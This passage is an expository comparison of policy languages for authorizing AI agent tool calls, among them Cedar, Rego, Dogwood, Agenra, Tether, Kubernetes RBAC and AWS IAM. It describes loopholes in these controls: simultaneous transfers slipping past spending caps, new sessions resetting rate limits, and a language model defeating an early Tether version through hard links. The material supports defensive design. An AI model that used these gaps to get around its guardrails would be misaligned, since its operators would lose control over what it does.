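An edit can also look stricter than it is. In an example from AWS, an agent may apply bulk discounts to orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited-edition product. Somebody then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the order also has more than 200 items. Adding a condition usually narrows a permission, but this one narrows the exception and so widens the permission. The old rule refused a discount on 73 limited-edition items, and the new one allows it. Cedar's analysis shows that the discount action has become more permissive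 and that refunds are unchanged.

This report is easy to read because it has a separate line for each action. With a catch-all action, the solver could still detect the change, but the report would have only one line, marked "more permissive", and the author would have to work out which tool was responsible.

The analysis can also find faults in a single version of the rules. In one AWS example, a permit rule requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, so it never applies. In another, a rule covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it always applies. In a third, a permit rule allows gold customers refunds under $100, but a forbid rule on refunds under $500 cancels it completely. If an administrator tries to attach rules with faults like these to AWS's agent gateway, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem.

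Some mistakes can be found only if the author states what the rules should achieve. One Cloud Please describes a rule whose author wanted owners to have access to their resources unless the resources were restricted. Because of how Cedar groups `if` and `&&`, the rule gives owners access to restricted resources too. A general check would not flag the rule, because it is correctly typed and allows some requests while refusing others. The author could find the fault by using the solver to check whether anyone can access a restricted resource.

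### Why the solver can always answer

The results are only useful if the formulas match Cedar's behaviour exactly. The translation has to be sound, so that two sets of rules are equivalent whenever the solver reports that they are. It also has to be complete, so that every difference the solver reports could occur in practice.

Groups make completeness difficult. For example, team A can't be in team B while team B is in team A, because Cedar doesn't allow circular membership. But a solver that treats membership as an arbitrary relation would report this as possible, and the policy author would waste time on a false alarm. Cutler and colleagues prevent this by adding a law that no team may contain itself, directly or indirectly, but they state it only for the entities that the rules in question refer to, which here are A and B. Stating it for all of the infinitely many possible teams would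 make the problem undecidable, meaning that no method is guaranteed to give an answer. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the restricted law is enough, and AWS has since completed a machine-checked proof in Lean.

This works because Cedar is limited. Its rules can't loop, its numbers have a fixed size, and its pattern matching supports only wildcards, as in `*.jpg`. Each restriction excludes some policies a shop might want.

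### Rego's rules over any document

Many companies use Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine that runs Rego, for tasks besides permissions, such as checking changes to Kubernetes. OPA takes a document in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and applies rules that compute values from it. The refund rule might look like this:

```
package shop

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.principal == "support_agent"
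    input.action == "process_refund"
    input.context.amount < 500
}
```

`allow` is true if all three lines in the braces hold. The author writes a second `allow` rule to express "or". The shop chose the field names `principal`, `action` and `context`, which have no special meaning in Rego. If the gateway sends the tool's name in a field called `tool` instead, the second line never holds and OPA refuses every refund.

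OPA attaches no special meaning to "allow" or "forbid" either. In Cedar, a forbid rule overrides every permit rule automatically, but a Rego author has to arrange this:

```
allow if {
    permitted
    not forbidden
}
```

If the author forgets the last line, the forbid rules have no effect. The author can't just add a rule that sets `allow` to false for old orders, because OPA reports an error when two rules give the same variable different values. Cutler and colleagues object that every team can invent its own conventions, which later readers have to work out. The first line of the refund policy, `default allow := false`, is also optional. Without it, a request that matches no rule gets no answer, and the calling program must treat that as a refusal.

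In exchange, Rego can express much that Cedar cannot. *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar*, by Styra, which created OPA, points to rules that loop through a list, helper functions shared by several rules, and answers other than yes or no. Suppose the shop adds a tool that pays a batch of refunds. A Rego rule can require every refund in the batch to be under $500. Cedar can test whether a set contains certain values but can't apply a comparison to each member, so the gateway would have to find the largest amount and pass it to Cedar as a derived attribute. Rego could also return "allowed, but ask a manager first", while Cedar would need two separate decisions or an agreed action name.

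Some policies are easier to write in Cedar than in Rego, such as those that depend on nested groups. In TinyTodo, a user can have access through a team that belongs to another team. Cedar's `in` operator follows such chains automatically. In Rego, the policy author has to call a graph-search library function or have the application compute all indirect memberships beforehand.

### What tests and schemas can recover

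People writing Rego can check their work in several ways, such as attaching a JSON schema to a rule so that OPA reports misspelt fields and some mismatched types. Cutler and colleagues criticise this check because its designers neither specified it carefully nor proved it sound. It also doesn't link each action to its arguments, because the schema is attached to a rule or a file and OPA has no list of tools and the arguments they take.

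Tests can check some of what Cedar's analysis checks. The shop could test that the rules allow a refund of $499 and refuse one of $500, and that they refuse a refund with no amount. These tests run quickly and catch old mistakes that return. But they check only the requests that somebody thought of, and the author of the discount edit would have needed to think of an order for between 50 and 200 limited-edition items.

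OPA can also evaluate rules against an incomplete request, which is called partial evaluation. For example, if the principal is the support agent and the action is process_refund, the refund policy reduces to a single condition, `amount < 500`. A reviewer can read this more easily than the full policy, and a program can turn such conditions into a database query that fetches only the records a user may see. Cedar offers partial evaluation too, and Amazon's agent gateway uses it to hide tools that the rules would never allow. Partial evaluation simplifies the rules for one kind of request, but it doesn't prove that two policies are equivalent.

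A complete analyser for Rego would be hard to build, because it would have to represent exactly Rego's functions for text patterns, graphs and network requests. Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego derives from Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because the theorem depends on rules that refer to themselves, which OPA rejects. A tool for a restricted part of Rego is more realistic, and a shop that kept its rules as simple as the refund example would lose little by the restriction.

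### Missing arguments and evaluation errors

When a request lacks a field that a rule needs, the result depends on the language, on whether the rule permits or forbids, and in Rego also on how the author phrased the test. The table shows the effect of each rule on a refund with no amount.

| Rule | Test | In Cedar | In Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | amount < 500 | gives no permission | gives no permission |
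| Permit | not (amount >= 500) | gives no permission | gives permission |
| Forbid | amount >= 500 | does not block | does not block |
| Forbid | not (amount < 500) | does not block | blocks |

Cedar skips any rule that reads a missing field, so rephrasing the test makes no difference. In the source code of Cedar 4.11.0, such a rule counts as unsatisfied, whether it permits or forbids.

In Rego, a test on a missing field is undefined, which is neither true nor false, and `not` turns undefined into true. The two ways of writing the limit are equivalent for every actual number, but they give opposite results when the amount is missing. The second row is the dangerous one, because a permit rule that looks cautious ("not $500 or more") allows a refund of unknown size. A Rego author can make both kinds of rule handle a missing amount safely by testing for the acceptable case, `amount < 500`, and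 putting `not` in front of it only in forbid rules.

One Cloud Please describes a Cedar forbid rule of the kind in the table's last row. A permit rule lets everyone connect to all of a company's servers, and a forbid rule blocks the administrators' server unless a field called viaAdminNetwork is true. When a connection comes from outside the administrators' network, the application omits this field instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule then fails with an error but the permit rule still applies, so an outsider can reach the administrators' server. The application could prevent this by refusing access whenever Cedar returns "allow" with errors.

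A schema helps here. If it declares the field as optional, the validator insists that a rule check for the field before reading it. But the author still has to put the check in the right place. The validator accepts both of these rules:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context has amount && context.amount >= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
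unless { context has amount && context.amount < 500 };
```

The first rule does not stop a refund with no amount, but the second does. The shop's simplest protection is to declare the amount as required in the schema and have the gateway reject any call that doesn't fit it.

Arithmetic can cause the same problem. If a forbid rule adds two arguments and the model supplies numbers whose sum overflows, Cedar skips the rule. The validator doesn't detect this. By default, Rego treats an error in a built-in function, such as converting "abc" to a number, as undefined, so the table applies to these errors too. In OPA's strict mode, these errors stop the evaluation.

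### Measurements of speed

Cedar's restrictions also limit how long a decision can take. Evaluation time usually grows in proportion to the size of the rules and data, and at worst with the square of that size, when a rule compares large sets. In Rego, the worst case is exponential, although Cutler and colleagues expect typical permission rules to stay well below that. They think the bigger practical problem is that a small change to a rule can unexpectedly slow it down.

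In 2024 Cedar's developers, most of whom worked at AWS, compared it with Rego and with OpenFGA, a system for relationship-based access control. They used three applications: TinyTodo and two that the makers of OpenFGA had published as examples, modelled on Google Drive and GitHub. For each application and size, they generated 200 random data sets with 500 requests each, for a total of 100,000. They timed only the decision, with all rules and data already in memory, and checked that the three engines agreed on every request.

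Rego's median time was 42.8 to 80.8 times Cedar's, depending on the application, and OpenFGA's was 28.7 to 35.2 times Cedar's. On the Google Drive example, increasing the users, groups, documents and folders from 5 of each to 50 raised Rego's median from 76 to 676 microseconds and Cedar's from 4 to 5.

The choice of applications favoured Cedar over Rego because all three depend on chains of membership, which Cedar handles natively and Rego had to search for on each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the chains in advance. The refund rule has no such chains, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how Cedar and Rego would compare on it. The comparison with OpenFGA is also weak because it used OpenFGA's in-memory store, which the developers intended mainly for debugging and hadn't optimised. The test used Cedar 3.0.1 and OPA 0.61.0,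 and both projects have released many versions since.

The difference hardly matters for an agent that makes one tool call at a time, because the language model usually takes far longer to choose the call than even Rego's 676 microseconds. Speed matters more when a single call needs many authorisation decisions. At these speeds, filtering 1,000 search results by permission would take about 0.7 seconds with Rego and 0.005 seconds with Cedar.

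Slicing gave mixed results. Cutler and colleagues rewrote the Google Drive and GitHub examples so that each grant of access became its own rule, naming a principal and a resource. This produced many rules, and slicing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster than evaluating all of them. The original versions kept the grants as data and had only a few rules. The sliced version was about 18 percent faster than the original for GitHub but 94 percent slower for Google Drive. A shop that stores each employee's refund limit as data therefore shouldn't expect to gain much speed by turning the limits into separate rules.

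The team also timed the solver by splitting every rule that listed several actions into separate rules and checking whether the result was equivalent to the original. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to run every time somebody saves an edit. In a second version of the test, they added a new action to the group "write to repository". The original rules applied to the whole group and so covered the new action, but the split rules missed it because they named only the old ones. The solver found the difference in 55 to 134 milliseconds. The shop's rules could become inconsistent in the same way if it added a tool to a group of actions, because any rules that list the group's actions individually would miss the new tool.

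### Security comparisons

In 2024, AWS commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. According to *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, a post on a forum for security designers, the firm drew up a general model of systems that use such languages, listed the threats to those systems, and judged how well each language countered each threat. The firm did not run the engines.

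The security firm Doyensec later turned this approach into 27 automated tests. Teleport, whose own engine was among those tested, funded the work. According to Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, Cedar passed 17 tests and failed 4, and the other 6 didn't apply to it. Rego passed 7 and failed 18, and the other 2 didn't apply.

These totals make Rego look worse than it is. Several tests penalise it for having features that Cedar lacks, such as functions that make network requests. An organisation can avoid those functions or configure OPA to disallow them, but must then make sure that nobody turns them back on. Some of the results, including 9 of Cedar's 21, are predictions rather than measurements. In the timing tests, Rego failed with 1,000 sets of data but passed with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests noise. Doyensec recommends using the tests to track one engine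 from version to version and discourages using them to rank the engines.

The individual results on missing values and errors are more informative and agree with the languages' rules. Rego failed the two tests on undefined values, one of which concerned negation, and Cedar passed both. Cedar failed the test on overflow and missing entities because its validator doesn't catch them. Rego also failed the test that requires deny rules to hold when an error occurs, and Cedar was predicted to fail it.

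## Formal models of rules that depend on earlier calls

Cedar gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request, rules and data, whatever the agent has done in between. This makes its decisions easy to audit, but it leaves out limits that depend on earlier calls. Suppose the shop wants to stop its agent from emailing anyone outside the company after reading confidential data. The agent emails a courier about a delivery, reads a customer's payment record, and then sends the courier the same email again. The policy should allow the first email and block the second, but both requests have the same principal, action, resource and arguments. A rule on action types would therefore allow both or block both, and so would a property filter, however many arguments it tests.

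Running totals cause the same difficulty. A limit of $500 per refund allows ten refunds of $450, which total $4,500.

An application can work around this manually with session attributes. The gateway could set a field called confidential_read once the agent has opened a payment record, and an ordinary Cedar rule could test that field before each email. The engine's answer is then a function f(p, a, r, c, h), where h is a summary of the session so far that trusted code has to compute. Three designs published in 2026 make this summary part of the policy system. Dogwood keeps a log of events, Agenra counts how often the agent has used each permission, and Tether attaches labels to data.

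### Dogwood: conditions on a log of events

Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released as open source in August 2026, accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds temporal conditions, which can refer to earlier calls in the session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines up to three kinds of event for each action. The engine records a request event when it authorises a call, a response event when the tool returns successfully, and an error event when a rule refuses the call or the tool fails. All three carry the call's arguments, and a response event also carries the tool's results.

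If the shop has a tool called get_payment_record, its email rule might look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
        Action::"get_payment_record"::request{ eventResource: resource }
}
unless { context.input.to like "*@shop.example" };
```

The condition `eventResource: resource` limits the search to events on the same resource as the current call, and Amazon's hosted version requires this condition. The rule works there because every call has the gateway as its resource. If the shop treated the mail account and the customer database as separate resources, the earlier read would never match, so the rule would block nothing.

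Four operators cover the common cases, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*:

- `formerly` tests whether an event happened within a period, such as a read in the last hour.
- `count_within` counts events, such as refunds in the last five minutes.
- `count_distinct_within` counts different values, such as the number of separate recipients.
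- `sum_within` adds up a field, such as the total refunded today.

All four are shorthand for formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, a logic for statements about past events, their timing and the values they carry.

Cedar still makes the decision. When the agent calls send_email, Dogwood's interpreter searches the log for a matching event and writes the result into a field of the request's context. Cedar then evaluates the rule as if its condition were `when { context.read_record_1h }`. Cedar receives the history as a derived attribute, like the yes/no field that recorded whether a customer owned an order.

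A condition can also compare the result of an earlier call with an argument of the current one. In one AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the last hour. This stops the model from paying an account number it has made up. It offers less protection against an attacker who can steer the model, because the model could look up the attacker's account first if the rules allow it.

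### Three transfers at once

The choice between request and response events can determine whether a limit works. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time. All three reach the engine before any has completed.

| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
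| Second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

Dogwood includes the current request in a sum of requests, so the third transfer takes the total over the cap. A sum of responses stays at zero until the first transfer completes, and by then transfers totalling $6,000 are under way. The two rules differ by one word, and a test that runs the transfers one at a time might not reveal the second rule's fault.

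A spending cap that sums requests can refuse transfers that are within the limit, because an authorised transfer that fails at the bank still counts. This is usually better than allowing too much spending. Other rules must match responses. For example, a rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last one would block every transfer if it matched requests, because each call would match its own request event.

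AWS's sample rule for single-use approvals appears to have the same weakness under concurrency. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. Two transfers sent together after one approval would both satisfy that condition.

### Limits of the session and loss of analysis

In Amazon's gateway, a rule can refer only to events in the current session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a new session starts a new count. If a customer-service application sets the identifier itself, a rate limit can still restrict a manipulated model, but someone who controls the application can get around it by starting new sessions. A rule's time window can't exceed 24 hours, so a monthly refund budget has to be enforced elsewhere.

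Changing the temporal rules ends all active sessions, because the recorded history may not fit the new rules. The next session starts with an empty log. If the agent continues the same conversation, the model may still have the payment record in its context, but the log no longer contains the event that would block the email. The shop should therefore restart its agents along with their sessions.

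Cedar's automated policy analysis also doesn't cover Dogwood's temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason. The translation into context fields suggests why the analysis falls short. If one field records whether a read happened in the last five minutes and another whether one happened in the last hour, a solver that treats them as unrelated yes/no values will consider the impossible case where the first is true and the second false. Dogwood's evaluation may also slow down as the log grows, whereas the time Cedar takes to reach a decision doesn't depend on the length of the session.

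AWS may be closing part of this gap. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes its Greenlight service, which was in preview in December 2026. Greenlight checks rules for conflicts and deploys them to Amazon's agent gateway or to Strands Box, a sandbox that uses Dogwood. According to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, it also searches through combinations of tool calls and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. If it finds none, the proof covers only the rules and the system as the customer modelled them. It is unclear whether the search covers Dogwood's temporal conditions.

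### Agenra: permissions that the agent uses up

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) make the count part of the permission. An Agenra permission authorises an action on a resource a limited number of times, once by default, and each use reduces the number remaining by one. The paper calls such authority consumable.

Developers first declare what each tool does. The declaration for an email tool might list the effect `message.send(recipient)`, which names a kind of operation and the argument that identifies its resource. An email to two people then needs two units, one per recipient. A permission can also restrict arguments to a list of values or a numeric range, so it combines an action type with a property filter. Every effect needs a permission on both the user list and the application list, and the lower of the two limits applies.

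The engine deducts the unit before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails, so an agent can't send a message twice by claiming that the first attempt failed. This resembles summing requests in Dogwood. Agenra also processes one call at a time, so simultaneous calls cannot bypass a counter.

Consumable permissions make edits harder to judge. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The engine searches the permissions in order and uses up the first one that fits. Originally, the first permission covers one deletion of B and the second covers one deletion of A. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover one deletion of either object.

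| Calls | Original permissions | After widening the first |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both succeed | B fails |
| B, then A | both succeed | both succeed |
| A, then A | second call fails | both succeed |

Once the first permission is widened to cover A as well, deleting A uses it up. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B and the legitimate task fails halfway. The agent can, however, delete A a second time, which the task forbids.

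Comparing single requests would miss both problems, because an agent that has made no calls yet may delete A or B under either version. A test that deletes B first would also miss the lost workflow.

Even a more sophisticated engine cannot always save the right permission for later, because the right choice depends on what the agent will do next. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, and another covers deleting A or C. If the agent deletes A first, the engine must use up one of them, which blocks a later deletion of B if it uses the first or C if it uses the second. Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved this limit for digital-rights licences in 2006, and Shivakumar and colleagues checked this two-permission case in Lean.

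### Checking an edit against whole workflows

Agenra treats preservation and safety as separate properties of an edit. An edit preserves existing behaviour if every sequence of calls that worked before still works, and it is safe if the new rules exclude forbidden sequences. For example, adding a second permission to delete A at the end of the original list preserves every earlier sequence, but it lets the agent delete A twice.

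To certify preservation, Agenra relates the usage counters under the old rules to those under the new ones. The starting counters must be related. From any related counters, the new rules must allow every call that the old rules allow, and the resulting counters must again be related. By induction, the new rules then allow every sequence that the old rules allowed. Preservation always holds when an edit raises a quota, adds permissions at the end, or swaps neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call. For other edits, software proposes a relation and Lean checks it.

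Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 edits that they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence to determine which edits lost a workflow. Agenra certified all 21 edits that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. Sixteen of the 21 followed the simple patterns, and the other five needed a relation checked in Lean. This shows that the method is not too cautious to be useful, but the test used small policies and did not sample edits from real maintenance.

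One real edit came from Dyad, an open-source application builder that raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the increase, but the certificate covers only successful messages within one period, because the model omits Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its quota resets.

Agenra's proofs assume that tools do what their declarations state and that the Python code around the Lean core passes on calls correctly. In one test, a tool deleted several objects but declared fewer effects, and the engine allowed a deletion that nobody had authorised. Trials with live agents provide little further evidence for the language. Fixed attacks made an unguarded agent built on the Qwen model send a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra and a guard the researchers wrote by hand each reduced this to zero, so Agenra's distinctive benefit is that it checks edits.

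### Tether: labels that follow the data

Dogwood and Agenra both depend on tools whose behaviour is known in advance, which is a poor fit for an agent that runs shell commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) observes what a command does instead of predicting it. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and translates its calls to the operating system into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy, delete and uploadNet. If the rules permit all the actions, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

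Each file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and so does the agent's context, meaning whatever the model has seen. Write σ(x) for the label of file x, T for the label of the context, and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels. In simplified form, the main updates are:

- read(x): T becomes T ⊔ σ(x).
- write(x): σ(x) becomes σ(x) ⊔ T.
- copy(x, y): σ(y) becomes σ(x).

Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. One rule permits uploadNet only if the file's label is Public. It allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy has changed the report's label to Sensitive. If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy also gets the Sensitive label.

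A Dogwood condition would have to trace the data back through the log one copy at a time, so it could handle only a fixed number of copies. A broader Dogwood rule could forbid all uploads after any access to the inventory, but it would also stop the agent from sending unrelated reports.

Tether's labels can also be too strict. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. A search through the whole disk counts as reading every secret file on it.

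### What Tether proves and what it leaves to trust

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule language in Lean and proved general facts about it, such as that adding a permissive rule can't override a local denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests, for sequences of any length. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. Cedar's analysis can't prove such properties because it covers single requests rather than whole sessions.

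Tether was tested on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. It blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent), mostly because the agent had edited protected files without being asked to. Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught 91.6 percent of the same attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of harmless runs. When Auto Mode was given Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2 percent of the attacks and blocked 3.5 percent of harmless runs.

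The perfect score applies only within Tether's scope. The main test excluded runs with background processes and database operations, which Tether can block but cannot yet follow in detail. It also excluded attacks that depend on the meaning of the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. The researchers counted 28.2 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 percent of LinuxArena runs as needing somebody or something to read the content. They had also refined the policy using benchmark traces, so it might block more harmless work elsewhere.

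The proofs begin with the abstract actions, so they give no protection if Tether translates a command into the wrong action. Users have to trust the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy, Lean and the translation, which is the most exposed of these. When a language model tried to get past an early version, it succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, partly because Tether did not account for hard links, which give one file a second name. Two further versions brought the success rate down to zero on the ten tasks tested.

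### How events get their names

A property filter can express all these limits because a request can include history as an attribute. Rules on action types can do the same only if the gateway renames a call based on earlier calls, for instance to send_email_after_confidential_read. Each fact about the past can then multiply the number of types, as the extra properties of a refund did.

But code can compute the attribute only if it can recognise the relevant events, which depends on how they are named. Dogwood takes one action per tool from the MCP tool list, and its schema gives each action's events their own typed fields. With a catch-all action, the log would contain only call_tool events, and every condition would have to match the tool's name as text. A misspelt name could then disable a forbid rule without anyone noticing.

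Like other forbid rules on a tool's name, the Dogwood rule above would not cover a second tool that reads payment records. In Agenra, the developer must declare the new tool's effects and the label of its source before the agent can use it, and existing rules on labels then apply. In Tether, a new program that reads a labelled file produces the same read action as an old one, so the rules need no change, though somebody still has to decide which files are secret.

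## Older systems in use: Kubernetes, AWS, SELinux and OAuth

Dogwood, Agenra and Tether are too new to have much of a track record. Kubernetes, AWS, SELinux and OAuth have controlled access to real systems for a decade or more, and in each of them a single permission turned out to cover both harmless and dangerous requests. Their manuals, standards and design proposals describe how the maintainers dealt with this and what drawbacks resulted.

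### Kubernetes: one permission for every pod

Kubernetes runs software in pods, each of which holds one or more containers. Its standard rules, known as RBAC (role-based access control), pair verbs with kinds of resource. A rule that lets developers create pods looks like this:

```
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs:     ["create"]
```

Suppose a developer asks to create two pods. One runs a web server, and the other runs in privileged mode, which gives it full access to the underlying machine and all its data. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* (2021) states that to RBAC "a Pod is a Pod is a Pod". The rule allows both requests because they have the same verb and kind of resource.

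Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create pods in a namespace (a section of the cluster) also implicitly grants access to the namespace's secrets, such as passwords, and the permissions of its service accounts. A pod can load any of those secrets and run under any of those accounts.

RBAC couldn't inspect a pod's settings, so the developers put that check in admission control, which examines an object after RBAC approves the request and before Kubernetes stores the object. From 2016, the main built-in tool for restricting pods at this stage was PodSecurityPolicy. An administrator listed the settings a pod could have, then used RBAC to grant permission to use each list.

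Kubernetes removed PodSecurityPolicy in version 1.25, for several reasons given in *PodSecurityPolicy* (Kubernetes, 2022). Either the user or the pod's own service account could hold the permission to use a policy, which made it easy to grant too much permission and hard to tell which policy applied. Once switched on, PodSecurityPolicy refused every pod that no policy covered, and it had no trial mode to show which pods it would block. These faults come from how administrators assigned and introduced the policies, so they are weak evidence against rules that test properties.

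Most users needed only two or three policies, so the replacement offers three named levels, Privileged, Baseline and Restricted. An administrator chooses one for each namespace with a label. The developers in effect compiled many conditions into three names, much as the shop's gateway could compile its filters into action types. Administrators who need anything more specific have to add other software. Administrators also have to watch who can edit a namespace, because a user who can change its label can choose a looser level.

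### Rules that inspect the object

Gatekeeper, which runs Rego rules inside Kubernetes, is one of these additions. It works through a webhook, meaning that Kubernetes sends each new object to a separate program and waits for its answer. A rule against privileged containers, simplified from KubeSphere's *prohibit the creation of privileged containers*, looks like this:

```
violation[{"msg": msg}] {
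    input.review.kind.kind == "Pod"
    container := input.review.object.spec.containers[_]
    container.securityContext.privileged == true
    msg := "Privileged containers are not allowed"
}
```

The symbol `[_]` stands for any item in the list, so a single privileged container produces a violation, and Gatekeeper then refuses the pod.

A property rule has to check everywhere the property can occur. Pods can also have init containers, which run before the main ones, and the rule above doesn't check them. The version in Google Cloud's *Apply custom Pod-level security policies using Gatekeeper* uses a helper called `input_containers` to collect the different kinds of container, then loops through them. Exceptions can be too broad. Open Policy Agent's *privileged containers* lets administrators exempt images (the packages from which containers start) by the first part of their names. It recommends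 writing the full name, including the domain, because a short prefix might also exempt an image from an untrusted source.

Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022) describes the drawbacks of webhooks. Somebody has to host and maintain the extra program, and every check adds a network request. If the program stops responding, the cluster must either refuse changes or let them through unchecked. Attackers can also target the program. According to Sessionize's *Authorized?*, anything on a cluster's service network can reach an admission webhook without logging in, a weakness that the "IngressNightmare" vulnerability of 2025 exposed.

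Kubernetes now has a built-in alternative, Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, which became stable in version 1.30. It evaluates rules inside the Kubernetes server, in a small language for conditions called CEL (Common Expression Language). The same test might look like this:

```
matchConstraints:
  resourceRules:
  - apiGroups:   [""]
    apiVersions: ["v1"]
    operations:  ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
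    resources:   ["pods"]
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.containers.all(c,
      !has(c.securityContext) ||
      !has(c.securityContext.privileged) ||
      !c.securityContext.privileged)
```

The first part selects operations and resources by name, as RBAC does. The second part tests the object. It uses `has` because reading a missing field in CEL causes an error.

The designers considered dropping the first part and leaving all the matching to CEL, which would have come close to a catch-all action. They kept it for several reasons. Kubernetes users already knew this kind of matching, and software can index it to find the relevant rules quickly. A match can only be true or false, whereas a CEL expression can also fail with an error. And once a rule is limited to pods, a type checker can determine which fields `object` has.

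A rule can also read its limits from a separate settings object. In an example from the proposal, the expression `object.spec.replicas <= params.maxReplicas` restricts how many copies of a program may run. One settings object sets the maximum to 3 for test environments and another sets it to 100 elsewhere, so administrators don't need a separate rule for each limit. This takes more configuration, because a single check can depend on four objects (the rule, the settings, the definition of the settings' format, and a binding that connects them). The check can't work if one of them is missing or refers to something that doesn't exist.

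### Granting too much and then refusing

Even with built-in rules, administrators have to work in two layers. To let Alice create storage volumes only in the class "dev", an administrator first gives her permission to create any volume, and then adds an admission rule that refuses the other classes. Käldström (2025), in *KEP-5681*, lists nine drawbacks of this arrangement. Among them are these:

- The administrator must activate the refusal before the grant, and later remove the grant before the refusal. Otherwise Alice can create any volume in the meantime.
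- Both layers have to specify that the rule is about Alice.
- Alice can't see the restriction when she asks Kubernetes what she may do. She finds out when a request fails.
- Anyone who can write admission rules can block every change in the cluster, so it is unsafe to let the administrator of a single namespace write them.

Käldström gives reasons against solving the problem by showing the object to the authoriser, the software that makes the first decision. Some requests contain no object. Decoding one before knowing whether the user could ever have permission wastes memory, and an attacker could exploit that to overload the server. Admission software may also change the object afterwards, so the authoriser could approve something different from what Kubernetes stores.

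Käldström proposes partial evaluation instead. When Alice asks to create a volume, the authoriser fills in her name, the verb and the kind of resource, leaving only the condition `object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"`. Kubernetes keeps this condition with the request and evaluates it once the object is final. If Eve has no permission to create volumes of any class, every rule reduces to false and Kubernetes refuses her request without decoding the object. The administrator can write one rule instead of two, and Alice can look up the condition in advance.

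This repair is still unfinished ten years after PodSecurityPolicy. Its first trial release has moved from version 1.36 to 1.37, and Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026) reported a change that adds support for it to the main server. The repair also covers only part of the problem, because Kubernetes limits conditional answers to writes and to connections such as opening a command line in a pod. Requests to read, list or watch objects must still get an unconditional answer.

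Many clusters may never need finer rules than RBAC allows. Although Käldström argues for finer rules, slides published under the name luxas.dev give Käldström's estimate that RBAC is probably the best choice for 90 percent of uses.

Kubernetes repaired another broad permission by splitting it. Monitoring tools used to need a permission called nodes/proxy to read data from the kubelet, the program that manages each machine. The same permission lets its holder run commands in every pod on that machine. Restricting a tool to the verb "get" doesn't prevent this, because a websocket, a two-way connection that can carry commands, starts as a GET request. Kubernetes (2026) announced that narrower permissions for common monitoring tasks had become generally available in version 1.36. Käldström's proposal mentions a filter that could also solve the problem by allowing requests only to addresses beginning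 with /pods/, but the narrower permissions were ready first.

### AWS: conditions that depend on each service

Amazon's cloud services set permissions through identity policies. Each statement in a policy has an effect (allow or deny), a list of actions, a list of resources and, optionally, conditions. An action has a name such as s3:GetObject, which reads a stored file. The language therefore supports both action types and property filters. Most of its gaps arise because individual services differ in what they let a statement restrict.

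Policy Sentry's *Wildcard-only section* explains that an AWS policy statement can limit s3:GetObject to particular files or folders. Other actions can't be limited to specific resources, so AWS requires the policy to give "*", meaning all resources. This can be reasonable, since some actions don't operate on a named resource. For some services, a policy can't name individual actions either, so it has to allow all of the service's actions or none.

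M&S Consulting ran into the problem with DescribeVolumes, an action that returns information about virtual disks. A policy that allowed it for one named volume had no effect, and AWS refused the call. A customer therefore couldn't let a program look up volume A while keeping volume B hidden. AWS's policy simulator incorrectly reported that the policy allowed the call. AWS promised in its documentation at the time that more actions would accept specific resources in 2014. Adding this support doesn't require a change to the policy language, but AWS has to do it service by service, and customers have to check long reference tables to find out which actions accept specific resources.

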